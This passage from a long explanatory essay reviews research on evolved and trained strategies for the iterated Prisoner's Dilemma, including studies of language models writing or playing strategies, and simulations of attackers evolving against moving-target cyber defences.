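| Lookup table | 2.955 (1st) | below 15th |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 (2nd) | 2.392 (6th) |
| 16-state machine | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| 16-state machine trained with errors | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| 4-state machine | 2.910 (8th) | 2.393 (5th) |
| Neural network trained with errors | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
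| DBS, written by hand | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |

DBS is Au and Nau's program for telling accidental defections from deliberate ones. Without errors, trained players took the top eleven places, ahead of DBS and every other human-designed strategy. Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

The best players never defect first. They cooperate fully with one another and get ahead by retaliating quickly against weaker strategies and exploiting some of them. They win few individual matches. The 16-state machine outscored at most 60 of its 175 opponents, while Always Defect outscored about 162 but finished far from the top.

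The lookup table has as many entries as the main part of Axelrod's strings, but it covers the opponent's first two moves instead of the third-last round. Tables that used opening moves generally did better, so an opponent's opening seems to be a useful clue to what kind of player it is. When Harper and colleagues limited a table to the last round, training produced Grim, which had also prevailed in many of the runs by Linster and by Kuan and Salecha.

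Without errors, the design hardly mattered. The best lookup table, the best finite-state machine and the hidden Markov model finished within 0.003 points of one another. Ashlock and colleagues had found that design did matter under coevolution, where the encoding also determines which opponents exist in the early generations. With a fixed library, every design faces the same opponents, and a long enough search can find a good reply using any design. With errors, the designs differed again. The lookup table fell out of the top 15, presumably because two recent rounds aren't enough to tell a slip from an apology or a retaliation.

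Training with errors lowered the 16-state machine's score by 0.03 points per round in error-free play and raised it by 0.14 points when errors occurred. Of the machines trained without errors, the four-state one overtook the 16-state one in the noisy tournament, so some of the larger machine's extra states may have served only to fit its training conditions.

These scores partly measure how well the players fit the opponents they were trained against, because those opponents made up most of the tournament's entrants. Harper and colleagues trained most of the players on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other strategies, and they expect the best settings to change as the library grows.

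The training goal also affects which strategies emerge. Harper and colleagues ran the same software with a different measure of success, the chance of taking over a population in a Moran process. In this model the program repeatedly copies one player, with better scorers more likely to be picked, and replaces a randomly chosen player with the copy. Two of the resulting strategies use a secret handshake to recognise and favour their own copies. They outscored most of their opponents in single matches but did not rank near the top on points. The strategies trained for tournament points instead cooperate with any willing partner.

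### States that a machine never uses

The trained machine never uses two of its 16 states. Harper and colleagues describe this as the algorithm removing states it doesn't need, but chance alone would produce about as many unused states. In a random 16-state machine, the probability that none of the 30 transitions from the other 15 states leads to a given state is (15/16)^30, or about 14%. On average, about two states besides the starting one therefore have no transitions from other states. Selection has no tendency to reconnect these states because they never affect the score.

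A machine that reached first place in the library a few years later also had unused states. Vincent and Fryer (2021), in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, began with a machine written by hand. Vincent used the average behaviour of the library's 80 best players to set four targets for how often the machine should cooperate: always after mutual cooperation, 40% of the time after the opponent exploited it, 50% after it exploited the opponent, and 20% after mutual defection. The ten-state Mealy machine has 20 transitions, five for each outcome, and Vincent chose the moves to fit the targets. For example, the machine cooperates on two of the five transitions that follow being exploited.

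The machine came 35th among the library's faster strategies, with a score of 2.702. Its actual cooperation rates were 100%, 40%, 84% and 46%. The last two differed from their targets because a machine doesn't use all its transitions equally often. Fifty generations of evolution then changed eight of the 20 transitions and moved it to fourth place. After another 500 generations, it came first.

The final machine has eight states and starts in state 5. Its possible moves between states are:

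| From state | To state |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 or 7 |
| 7 | 4 or 6 |
| 4 | 5 or 7 |
| 6 | 3 or 8 |
| 3 | 3 or 8 |
| 8 | 3 or 4 |

No route leads to states 1 or 2, so six states do all the work.

Vincent and Fryer removed the machine's two idle states, which can't change how it plays, yet its median score was 2.888 in the tournament before the removal and 2.878 in the one after. The same strategy's score can therefore differ by 0.01 points between tournaments, which is more than the machine's lead of 0.002 over the lookup table in the second. In the full tournament, which included the slow strategies, the lead was 0.016. The machine is among the best in the library and probably the best of the field it entered, but the scores at the very top are close. The result is stronger evidence about how many states a strategy needs, since six were enough to match or beat the 16-state machine.

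### How training produces absorbing states

The machine with six usable states has no absorbing state, since each state in the table can lead to another. The 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues trained without errors has one, state 4, and once there it defects for the rest of the match. In a master's thesis, *Understanding Sink State Formation in Finite State Machines Using the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pipes (2022) set out to learn where such states come from.

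Pipes trained machines with 18 states against opponents that ignore the history and defect with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0% to 100%. One group of machines evolved by mutation alone, in populations of 50 for up to 500 generations. Another group used reinforcement learning. Each of these machines kept a running average of the points that followed each move and each transition, and chose those with higher averages more often. After 25 million rounds, Pipes fixed the machine's best choices. For each opponent, Pipes trained 1,000 populations by evolution and 1,000 machines by reinforcement learning.

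| | Evolution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing states most common | When the opponent defects about 65% of the time | When the opponent always defects |
| Usual number | One at defection rates of 35% to 85%, otherwise none | None, except against constant defection |
| Effect on the score over 50 rounds | About 1 point higher with an absorbing state | About 1.3 points lower |
| Against Tit for Tat | Rare | Rare |

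A random 18-state machine would contain an absorbing state only about one time in 18, so evolution against unpredictable opponents clearly favours absorbing states. Pipes suggests that they restore some consistency when the opponent's behaviour is erratic. A simpler explanation is that nothing a player does can influence these opponents, so the payoffs make defection the best reply every time, and a machine can defect reliably by staying in one state. Against an opponent that always makes the same move, the machine never uses one of the two transitions from each state. That transition can point anywhere, which may be why evolution rarely produced absorbing states at 0% and 100%.

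The score differences are small, and Tit for Tat is the only one of these opponents that can reward restraint. The thesis therefore shows that two training methods can produce different structures in the same kind of machine for the same task, but it gives little evidence about how well machines with absorbing states do against opponents that retaliate.

### How much of the past a machine uses

A machine with an absorbing state can react to something that happened hundreds of rounds earlier. Gaffney and colleagues measure how far back a strategy's memory reaches by its memory depth, the smallest number of recent rounds, including the player's own moves, that always determines its next move. Tit for Tat has a depth of one and Tit for Two Tats a depth of two. Many small machines have infinite depth.

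One of them is the player that tolerates a single defection, which Axelrod's strings could not represent. Under the name Fool Me Once, it came 14th in the tournament without errors. Its three states are these:

| State | Move | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | C | A | B |
| B | C | B | E |
| E | D | E | E |

After any number of rounds of mutual cooperation, the machine may be in state A or state B, depending on the moves before those rounds.

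To find such cases without trying every history, Gaffney and colleagues take pairs of states that the machine could be in after the same recent moves and check where each opponent move leads. In Fool Me Once, a cooperative move by the opponent leads from the pair (A, B) back to (A, B), so uncertainty about the machine's state can last indefinitely. In the two-state version of Tit for Tat, any move by the opponent sends both states to the same next state, so the state is known after one round. A machine has finitely many pairs of states, so the search always ends.

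Of the 17 finite-state machines then in the library, 13 had unlimited depth, including all five with 16 states and all four with two states.

A strategy can score highly without unlimited memory. One player trained by Harper and colleagues uses only the last round and came tenth in the tournament without errors, with 2.901 points. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, 52% of the time after being exploited, never after exploiting the opponent, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. The winner, a lookup table, scored only 0.054 more.

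### Modelling the opponent during the match

All these players are fixed before the match begins. In 2014, Marco Gaudesi and colleagues introduced Turan, a player that evolves a model of its opponent during the match. *Exploiting Evolutionary Modeling to Prevail in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournaments* (Gaudesi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2016) describes its successor, Tages.

The model is a nondeterministic Moore machine, in which the same move can lead to two or more next states. This allows a compact description of an opponent that sometimes forgives and sometimes doesn't. In every round, Tages does the following:

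1. It evolves a population of 100 candidate models for up to 300 generations. Good candidates could have produced the opponent's moves so far, would themselves score well against two standard opponents, and are small.
2. It takes the best model and simulates every possible sequence of its own next few moves.
3. It makes the first move of the sequence that earns the most.

A model's size limit depends on how accurately it has predicted the opponent's moves, so a model that has been right 75% of the time may have up to 75 states. Tages also plays the opposite of its chosen move 1% of the time to explore, and occasionally cooperates several times in a row to end a run of mutual defection.

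Tages's models of its opponents don't have to be correct to be useful. Against a version of Tit for Tat that defects if its opponent defected in any of the last three rounds, Tages predicted 96% of moves, although its model was seldom exact. Every model it built implied that the best reply was to cooperate. Against Tit for Two Tats, it learned to alternate between defection and cooperation and averaged 3.88 points. Its models were almost useless against an opponent that moved at random.

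From a pool of 37 strategies, Gaudesi and colleagues drew 100,000 random tournaments for each of six tournament sizes. Tages won 75.5% of the five-player tournaments it entered and 92.4% of those with thirty players, where the next best strategy won 10.8%.

However, Gaudesi and colleagues report that Tages averaged 4.97 points per round against win-stay, lose-shift, which can't be right. A player who exploits that strategy in one round faces a defection in the next, so no opponent can average more than 3 against it in a long match. The program that Gaudesi and colleagues used for win-stay, lose-shift probably differed from their description. The victory margins are still too large for one faulty opponent to explain.

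Two copies of Tages averaged about 1.4 points each. Each predicted the other correctly in 23% of rounds, and they eventually settled into defection. A weakened copy, with a tenth of the population and a tenth of the generations, scored 2.06 against the full version's 1.62, apparently because its simpler models fitted less closely to past moves that did not predict later ones. A population of Tages players would earn less than half of what Tit for Tat players earn together. The players trained by Harper and colleagues do better among themselves because they cooperate with one another.

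### Axelrod's second tournament, run again

Axelrod's evolutionary experiment used his second tournament as its environment, so its conclusions depend partly on whether that tournament's results were sound. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this with the original programs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code of all 63 strategies in the second survives. Knight and colleagues changed this code just enough for a modern compiler to accept it and connected it to the Axelrod library.

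Axelrod fixed five match lengths in advance but printed only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds). He gave the average as 151, so the missing length must have been about 156. He ran the tournament once, whereas Knight and colleagues ran it 25,000 times.

Tit for Tat had the highest average score, 2.878, and won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's strategy, a more elaborate relative of Tit for Tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation, averaged 2.861 and won 31%. It had come third in 1980. With other random numbers, Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. Most of the other strategies moved by three places or fewer.

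The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to 12th place, the largest change at the top of the ranking. Its program counts the opponent's cooperative moves but doesn't reset the count before the next match. Knight and colleagues corrected this, but they don't know whether the fault affected the published ranking.

In his report on the tournament, Axelrod had predicted a strategy's overall score from its scores against only five of the entries. Scores against the same five explained 96% of the variance in the new results, compared with 98% in his. This supports the idea behind his evolutionary experiment, which used eight entries to represent the whole field.

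The field suited Tit for Tat. Players cooperated in 75% of all moves, many entrants knew how well Tit for Tat had done in the first tournament, and the best strategies cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knight and colleagues changed the field in several ways:

| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Original 63, 1% errors | Cooperation falls from 75% to 65%; Borufsen's strategy comes 10th and beats Tit for Tat |
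| Original 63 plus one to four of 209 newer strategies | Tit for Tat wins 61% to 85% of the tournaments |
| Original 63 plus the strategies of a 2012 tournament | Tit for Tat comes fourth; a generous variant wins |
| All 272 strategies | The trained lookup table wins; Borufsen's strategy is the best of the original entries, in 16th place |
| All 272 strategies, 1% or 5% errors | The best original entry comes fifth or third |

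For the second row, Knight and colleagues assembled almost 79 million tournaments from matches they had already played. They had repeated each match length 250 times, so chance affected the results less than in the single runs. This may be why Tit for Tat won more often after one newcomer joined (85%) than in the reproduction (63%).

Tit for Tat's success was therefore a real property of that field, and a few new entrants could hardly change that, but its success doesn't carry over to fields with more varied players or with errors. The 16-state machine of Harper and colleagues came sixth among the 272, compared with fourth when only the library's own strategies took part, so it still performed reasonably well against a field it had not been trained on.

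### Language models that write strategies

Researchers have also used large language models to create strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in plain English, which GPT-4o then turned into Python functions. They generated 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style, 450 in all.

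The study used three prompt styles. The default prompt explained the game. In the "refine" style, the model also criticised and rewrote its first draft. The "prose" style began with a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and introduced the game only afterwards.

Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in practically every round, and its aggressive strategies did so in 30% of rounds. Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another in 21% of rounds. For both models, the neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suspect this results from training the models to match human values.

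To add selection, Willis and colleagues ran a Moran process with 12 players. Each player represents an attitude and draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for each match. There is no mutation, so a run ends when one attitude has taken over. The table shows how many of the 100 runs for each setting ended with only aggressive players. If all attitudes did equally well, this number would be about 33 when each attitude starts with four players, and about 67 when eight of the 12 players are aggressive at the start.

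| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude, default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude, refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |

Aggression was mostly a handicap, but less of one when players made errors. Willis and colleagues think that errors help aggressive players because an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. Aggressive players didn't clearly do better than chance in any of these settings, since 37 against an expected 33 is well within the variation of 100 runs.

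Willis and colleagues warn that GPT-4o poses a greater risk of aggressive outcomes. With the default prompt, its aggressive strategies average 1.81 against one another, while cooperative ones average 1.55 against them, so aggression is the best reply to aggression. Yet cooperative strategies average 3.00 among themselves. In a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, the payoffs work out at 1.94 per round for all three attitudes. The three attitudes were therefore almost exactly balanced at the starting point, which fits the result of 66.

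Most of the neutral and cooperative strategies cooperate first and then broadly play Tit for Tat, which a two-state machine can do. Claude's strategies often compare the two players' running totals, and a finite-state machine would need more and more states to do this as the match went on. With 10% errors, the cooperative strategies also scored differently from plain Tit for Tat, which averages 2.25 against its own copy when there are errors. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 with one another and Claude's averaged 2.07.

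### Language models that play move by move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models choose each move themselves. They prompted the models with the scores, the match history and the probability that the match would end after each round, and asked for a reason before each move. The models played alongside ten conventional strategies, including Tit for Tat, Grim and a program that uses Bayes' theorem to infer which of four simple strategies it faces.

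Each of the seven tournaments had five phases. Six tournaments had the full field of 24 players, two of each kind, who played 276 matches per phase. After each phase, a strategy's number of copies was multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded to a whole number. The models made almost 32,000 moves in all. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku joined for the last tournament, in which the three companies' models played only one another, the Bayesian program and a random player.

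| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI's model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Newer, with Claude (95.8%) | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

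The models differed most when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. Under the usual scores, another round is then too unlikely to support any cooperative equilibrium. Gemini almost always defected and ended with 16 of the 24 places. The other eight went to Suspicious Tit for Tat, which also opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

The cooperation rates are based on thousands of moves, but there is little evidence about evolutionary success. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the rounding rule hides modest differences in score. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. In the tournament with the newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this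 as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but it may only mean that no score was far enough from the average.

Four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, summarise each model's play. The same kind of description is exact for the trained player with one round of memory. By these probabilities, Gemini punished defection and exploited cooperators more readily than OpenAI's models, and Claude was the quickest to return to cooperation after being exploited.

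For a language model, though, the four numbers are averages and may leave out much of what determines a move. In one match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini justified a defection by counting the opponent's moves over the whole match and citing the chance that the game would end. The same Gemini model cooperated in 85% of moves in one tournament and 2% in another, so no single machine with fixed probabilities describes it across conditions. At most, it might behave like a different small machine under each prompt. Testing that would require checking whether earlier rounds help predict the model's next move once the last outcome is known. Newer models have since replaced all those in both studies. Models from about the same time differed so much that there is little reason to expect the same cooperation rates from their successors.

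## 2014: Miller's method applied to cyber attackers

In 2014, two simulations from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, used Miller's machines in a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma. An attacker develops ways to break into a computer system while a defender keeps changing that system. The players have nothing to gain by cooperating, because the attacker's successes are the defender's losses. Only the attacker evolves, so the design is closer to Axelrod's main experiment, in which strategies evolved against eight fixed opponents, than to Miller's coevolving populations.

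### Moving-target defence

Attackers often need only one flaw in a system, while defenders have to find and fix them all. An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, may also work on millions of machines because they all run the same software. Moving-target defence keeps changing the system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. In its glossary entry *moving target defense*, the US standards agency NIST gives the aims as increasing attackers' uncertainty, shortening their window of opportunity and raising their costs.

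*Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer, 2016) distinguishes five things a defender can change: the platform (the hardware and operating system), the environment in which programs run, the programs themselves, the format of the data, and the network. Most modern operating systems already randomise the memory addresses that programs use. The Lincoln Laboratory simulations cover platform changes. A service might run on one operating system for a minute and then move to another, where an exploit written for the first may fail. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), platform rotation and similar techniques are still not widely deployed, partly because the changes must come faster than attackers can adapt, often within seconds.

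Changing platforms can also help an attacker. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014) moved an application between up to five operating systems on a testbed. The application stayed on each system for 40 to 60 seconds, and they attacked it with two real exploits that worked on three of the five. Adding platforms raised the chance of success for an attacker who needed control for one to two minutes, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a vulnerable system. It lowered the chance when the attacker needed more than two minutes, because several vulnerable systems had to come up in a row. With three of five platforms vulnerable and no immediate repeats, the probability of a vulnerable one coming up is 3/5, of two in a row 3/5 × 2/4 = 30%, and of three in a row 15%.

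### Random switching or a diverse rotation

Two studies had given different advice on which platform should come next. In 2012, Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass found that a defender with several spam filters should switch between them uniformly at random, because attackers adapt to whatever they can predict. Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014), in *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, recommended a fixed rotation of platforms that differ as much as possible. In their model, an attacker gains nothing unless it holds the system for several turns in a row, so the defender should always move to the platform least likely to share the current one's flaws.

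Carter and colleagues measured how much platforms differ by running a code-similarity tool on the kernels (core programs) and standard device drivers of five operating systems. Scores range from 0 for entirely different code to 1 for identical code.

| | CentOS | Fedora | Debian | Gentoo | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CentOS** | 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| **Fedora** | 0.66 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
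| **Debian** | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| **Gentoo** | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.03 |
| **FreeBSD** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |

FreeBSD is the outlier, since the other four platforms are all versions of Linux. The diverse rotation consists of Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD, the three platforms that differ most from one another.

Carter and colleagues then simulated 500 trials of 100 turns each. In every trial they made one randomly chosen platform vulnerable, and made each of the others vulnerable with a probability equal to its similarity to that platform. Three turns in a row on a vulnerable platform counted as a compromise. Compromises occurred in 2% of trials with the rotation and in 79% with random switching.

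The similarity scores explain both figures. The rotation fails only if Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD are all vulnerable, which by these scores happens in about 1.6% of trials. Random switching never repeats a platform immediately but can return to it after one turn on another, so two vulnerable platforms are enough for three vulnerable turns in a row. At least two of the five are vulnerable in about 81% of trials.

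The attacker in these trials had every exploit from the start and did not learn, whereas Colbaugh and Glass's attacker learned but didn't need lasting access. Carter and colleagues considered the two results complementary and left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### A machine that decides what to work on

Winterrose and Carter modelled such an attacker. The defender has two operating systems, A and B, and runs one of them in each of 365 matches. The attacker starts with no exploits. In each match the attacker puts one unit of work into an exploit for A or for B and then observes which system the defender is running. Once an exploit has received enough work, it succeeds in every match where the defender runs the system it targets.

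The program randomly draws the amount of work each exploit requires, with a mean of 100 units and a variance of 30, so most exploits take between 90 and 110 units. The attacker doesn't know the amount in advance.

The attacker's strategy is one of Miller's 148-bit machines with a new meaning. The bit that stood for cooperation or defection now selects the exploit that receives the work. The two next-state entries apply when the defender runs A and when the defender runs B. The fitness of a machine is

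F = G + C − S

- G is the number of matches in which the attacker compromised the system.
- C is the number of exploits created, at one point each, whether or not they were of any use.
- S is the complexity cost, β × γ × τ. Here τ is the number of times the machine changed state, γ is the most a single match can pay (1), and β is a weight that Winterrose and Carter set to 0.1.

For example, an attacker who compromises 50 matches, creates two exploits and changes state 30 times scores 50 + 2 − 3 = 49. Rubinstein's players are penalized for every state they have, but here attackers are penalized only for moving between states, so unused states don't lower the score.

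In each generation, 30 machines played a full game against the same defender. The program copied 12 machines into the next generation, produced the other 18 by crossover, and flipped one bit in about half of the strings. Each run lasted 100 generations, and Winterrose and Carter did 100 runs for each setting.

The defender never changes its schedule in response to attacks. Winterrose and Carter justify this by assuming that the attackers use zero-day exploits, which target flaws the defender doesn't know about. The defender therefore never notices a break-in and has no reason to react.

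### Learning a schedule, or reading it from the first match

In the first set of games, the defender ran each system about half the time, following one of four schedules:

- A for 182 matches, then B for 183;
- the same single switch, but with the starting system chosen at random;
- A and B in strict alternation;
- a random choice in every match.

The attackers scored higher against the two defenders that switched only once. When A always came first, the evolved machines ignored A and built the exploit for B, so it was ready before B appeared. Every generation faced the same schedule, and machines that happened to start on B's exploit early left more copies, so the machines did not need to work out the schedule during a game. By the end of a run, the population had played 3,000 complete games against that defender. Winterrose and Carter compare this to an attacker who gathers information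 about a system before engaging it.

Choosing the starting system at random gave the defender little extra protection. The evolved attackers took the system in the first match as a sign of the whole schedule. Two states are enough for this:

| State | Works on the exploit for | Next state if the defender runs A | Next state if the defender runs B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | B | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 2 |

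The machine always works on the exploit for the system that is not running, and it has the same transitions as Tit for Tat. The exploit for the second system is ready by the second half, whichever system comes first. Winterrose and Carter compare this to randomised memory addresses, where one observation can defeat the protection.

Part of the attackers' advantage against these defenders came from the complexity cost. Suppose that an exploit takes exactly 100 units to create. Against a single switch from A to B, the machine in the table creates both exploits, compromises all 183 matches of the second half and changes state once, for a fitness of about 185. If the defender alternates instead, a machine that divides its work equally finishes both exploits at about match 200 and compromises the last 165 matches. To keep working on both exploits, it must change state at least every second match,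 because a machine that remains in the same state after a match with A and a match with B never leaves that state. These changes reduce its fitness by about 18 points, to about 149. Half of the difference in fitness comes from fewer compromised matches and half from the complexity cost. Winterrose and Carter also found that both contributed.

### Why the attackers misjudged the cost of an exploit

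Against the defender that always started with A, the evolved attackers worked on B's exploit for the first 182 matches, although the exploit was finished after about 100. Winterrose and Carter write that the attacker seems to believe an exploit requires about 182 units, and that this error was a robust feature of their model. They suspect that the attacker, who uses all available exploits in every match, cannot tell how much each one contributes.

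The encoding suggests a simpler explanation. The machine's only input is the system the defender is running, which stays A for 182 matches until the defender switches to B. By Neyman's counting argument, a 16-state machine therefore cannot work on one exploit for 100 matches and then change to the other. Winterrose and Carter report that the 16-state limit did not strongly affect the strategies, but a machine would need about 100 states to count that far.

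This limitation hurts the attacker more under some schedules than others. Winterrose and Carter also tested defenders that run A twice as often as B. The table compares three schedules with a single switch, again for an exploit cost of exactly 100. The numbers of compromised matches are calculated from the rules, not taken from simulations.

| Schedule | What the evolved attackers did | Matches compromised this way | Matches compromised with perfect timing |
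|---|---|---|---|
| A for 182, then B for 183 | Built B's exploit first | 183 | 247 |
| B for 122, then A for 243 | Built A's exploit first | 243 | 243 |
| A for 243, then B for 122 | Worked on A's exploit until the switch, then on B's | about 165 | 265 |

An attacker with perfect timing against the first schedule would work on A's exploit for 100 matches and on B's for the next 100. A's exploit would succeed in matches 101 to 182 and B's in matches 201 to 365. Against the second schedule, the attacker needs only one exploit and no counter. Winterrose and Carter found that attackers did best against this schedule and lost much of their potential against the third.

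For a machine that can only react to the platform, the best reply to the first schedule is to work on B's exploit from the start. Dividing the work between the two exploits during the first half compromises fewer than 183 matches. The evolved attackers had therefore found the best strategy their machines could represent, rather than misjudged the cost in that game.

However, evolution did not always produce the simplest machine. When A ran twice as often as B but the system changed every few matches, the attackers worked almost entirely on A's exploit. A machine can do this in one state with no complexity penalty, yet the evolved machines incurred a penalty that was not negligible. Winterrose and Carter think that the defender's frequent changes shaped the machines' transitions. Alternatively, 100 generations may have been too few to remove useless transitions.

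### Five platforms and a 692-bit machine

*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) combines an evolving attacker with Carter and colleagues' requirement of lasting access. The defender now has all five operating systems. The attacker earns a point for each consecutive compromised match from the third onward. Fitness is the total of these points, with no bonus for exploits and no penalty for complexity. An exploit costs 25 units on average, with a variance of 10.

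Each exploit always works against the system it targets, and works against any other system with a probability equal to the similarity score, drawn again in every match. The defender either switches systems at random, never using the same one twice in a row, or follows the rotation of Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD.

The machines react to two things, the platform they have just faced and whether their own attack succeeded. This requires a longer string:

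- Three bits select the exploit to work on. Two bits would distinguish only four exploits, and three allow up to eight.
- Five platforms and two results (success or failure) make ten possible observations. Each needs a four-bit next-state entry, as in Miller's string, so the transitions take 10 × 4 = 40 bits.

Each state therefore takes 3 + 40 = 43 bits. Sixteen states take 16 × 43 = 688 bits, and four more bits give the starting state, for a total of 692.

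| | Miller | Winterrose and Carter | Winterrose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's move | Cooperate or defect | Work on one of two exploits | Work on one of five exploits |
| What decides the next state | The opponent's move | The platform | The platform and the attack's success |
| Length of the string | 148 bits | 148 bits | 692 bits |
| Opponents | Other evolving machines | A fixed schedule | A fixed schedule |

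Knowing whether an attack succeeded makes counting less important. An attacker who has worked only on Fedora's exploit can tell that it is finished when an attack on Fedora succeeds, and a machine then needs only one transition to start on another exploit.

### Why attackers want FreeBSD in one case and avoid it in the other

The 30 random machines of the first generation divided their work about equally among the five exploits. Within a few generations, attackers facing the fixed rotation worked on FreeBSD more than on any other system, while attackers facing random switching largely neglected it.

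Winterrose and colleagues attribute this to how predictably FreeBSD appears. In the rotation, every three consecutive matches include FreeBSD once, so an attacker who can't break into it almost never earns anything. With random switching, the probability that three consecutive matches don't include FreeBSD is 4/5 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 45%.

The similarity scores make this more precise. The table gives the share of matches that would earn a point once the attacker has a given set of exploits, assuming the exploits succeed or fail independently.

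| Exploits the attacker has | Against the rotation | Against random switching |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD only | under 1% | under 1% |
| Fedora only | 2% | 22% |
| Fedora and Debian | 7% | 44% |
| All four Linux systems | 13% | 52% |
| Fedora and FreeBSD | 61% | 56% |
| Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD | 100% | 93% |

An attacker with exploits for Fedora and FreeBSD can fail against the rotation only on Debian's turn, when at least one of the two exploits works with probability 1 − (1 − 0.59) × (1 − 0.04), or about 61%. If the second exploit were for Debian instead of FreeBSD, the attacker would fail on FreeBSD's turn 93% of the time.

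Against random switching, a Fedora exploit is immediately useful because it often works on the other Linux systems too, while a FreeBSD exploit is almost useless by itself. Early selection therefore favours machines that ignore FreeBSD.

But avoiding FreeBSD is not the attacker's best reply to random switching. According to the table, an attacker who already has Fedora's exploit gains more from adding FreeBSD's than from adding Debian's. The evolved attackers may not have reached this strategy because a half-finished exploit adds nothing to the score. A mutant that diverts a few units of work to FreeBSD just delays its Linux exploits, and the diversion helps only once it reaches about 25 units. Axelrod's reciprocators were stuck at a local maximum for the same reason.

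### Games of 75, 100 and 125 matches

Which defence works better depends on how long the game lasts:

| Length of the game | Result after evolution |
|---|---|
| 75 matches | The rotation is better; attackers score much higher against random switching |
| 100 matches | The defences are about equal at first, and the rotation becomes slightly better |
| 125 matches | Random switching is better in every generation |

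The 100-match games show why. Against random switching, the best attackers began scoring around match 40. Against the rotation, they scored nothing until shortly before match 60, and their scores rose steeply only after about match 75. By then, an attacker who wastes no work can have an exploit for each of the three platforms in the rotation, which then offers no protection. The result therefore depends on the length of the game relative to the work needed to develop an exploit. The three lengths tested allow for three, four and five exploits.

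The advantage of random switching in long games seems to depend on the attackers' neglect of FreeBSD. Without a FreeBSD exploit, an attacker cannot score in much more than half of the matches, however many Linux exploits are available. An attacker could instead build exploits for Fedora, FreeBSD, Debian and CentOS in that order, at 25 units each and without waste. Based on the shares in the table, it would score about 68 points against random switching and 66 against the rotation in a game of 125 matches, so random switching would lose its advantage.

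Winterrose and colleagues recommend the diverse rotation when the defender can keep encounters short. They also advise defenders to monitor the outlier platform most closely, because advanced attackers will concentrate on it. Their results support this advice only for the fixed rotation, since attackers who faced random switching put little work into the outlier.

### What the simulations assume

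Each setting was repeated a hundred times, so the main patterns are unlikely to be accidents of single runs. The model's assumptions give more reason for doubt. Both defenders in the larger game follow a fixed rule, whatever the attacker does. In *What Is Your MOVE*, Knezevic, Picek and colleagues (2020) attribute the attackers' success in every case to the small number of resources and the use of only two defender strategies. They built a simulator in which both sides can evolve, and *Balancing security and performance for agility in dynamic threat environments* (2016) describes a defence that learns to adjust to a changing attacker.

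The costs are also assumptions. Winterrose and Carter set the mean cost of an exploit at 100 units in a game of 365 matches. In the later study it was 25 units, in games of 75 to 125 matches. Neither figure comes from data on how long real exploits take to develop. The better defence changes somewhere between 75 and 125 matches, and a different cost would move that point. To apply the result, a defender would have to estimate both the cost of an exploit and the length of the encounter.

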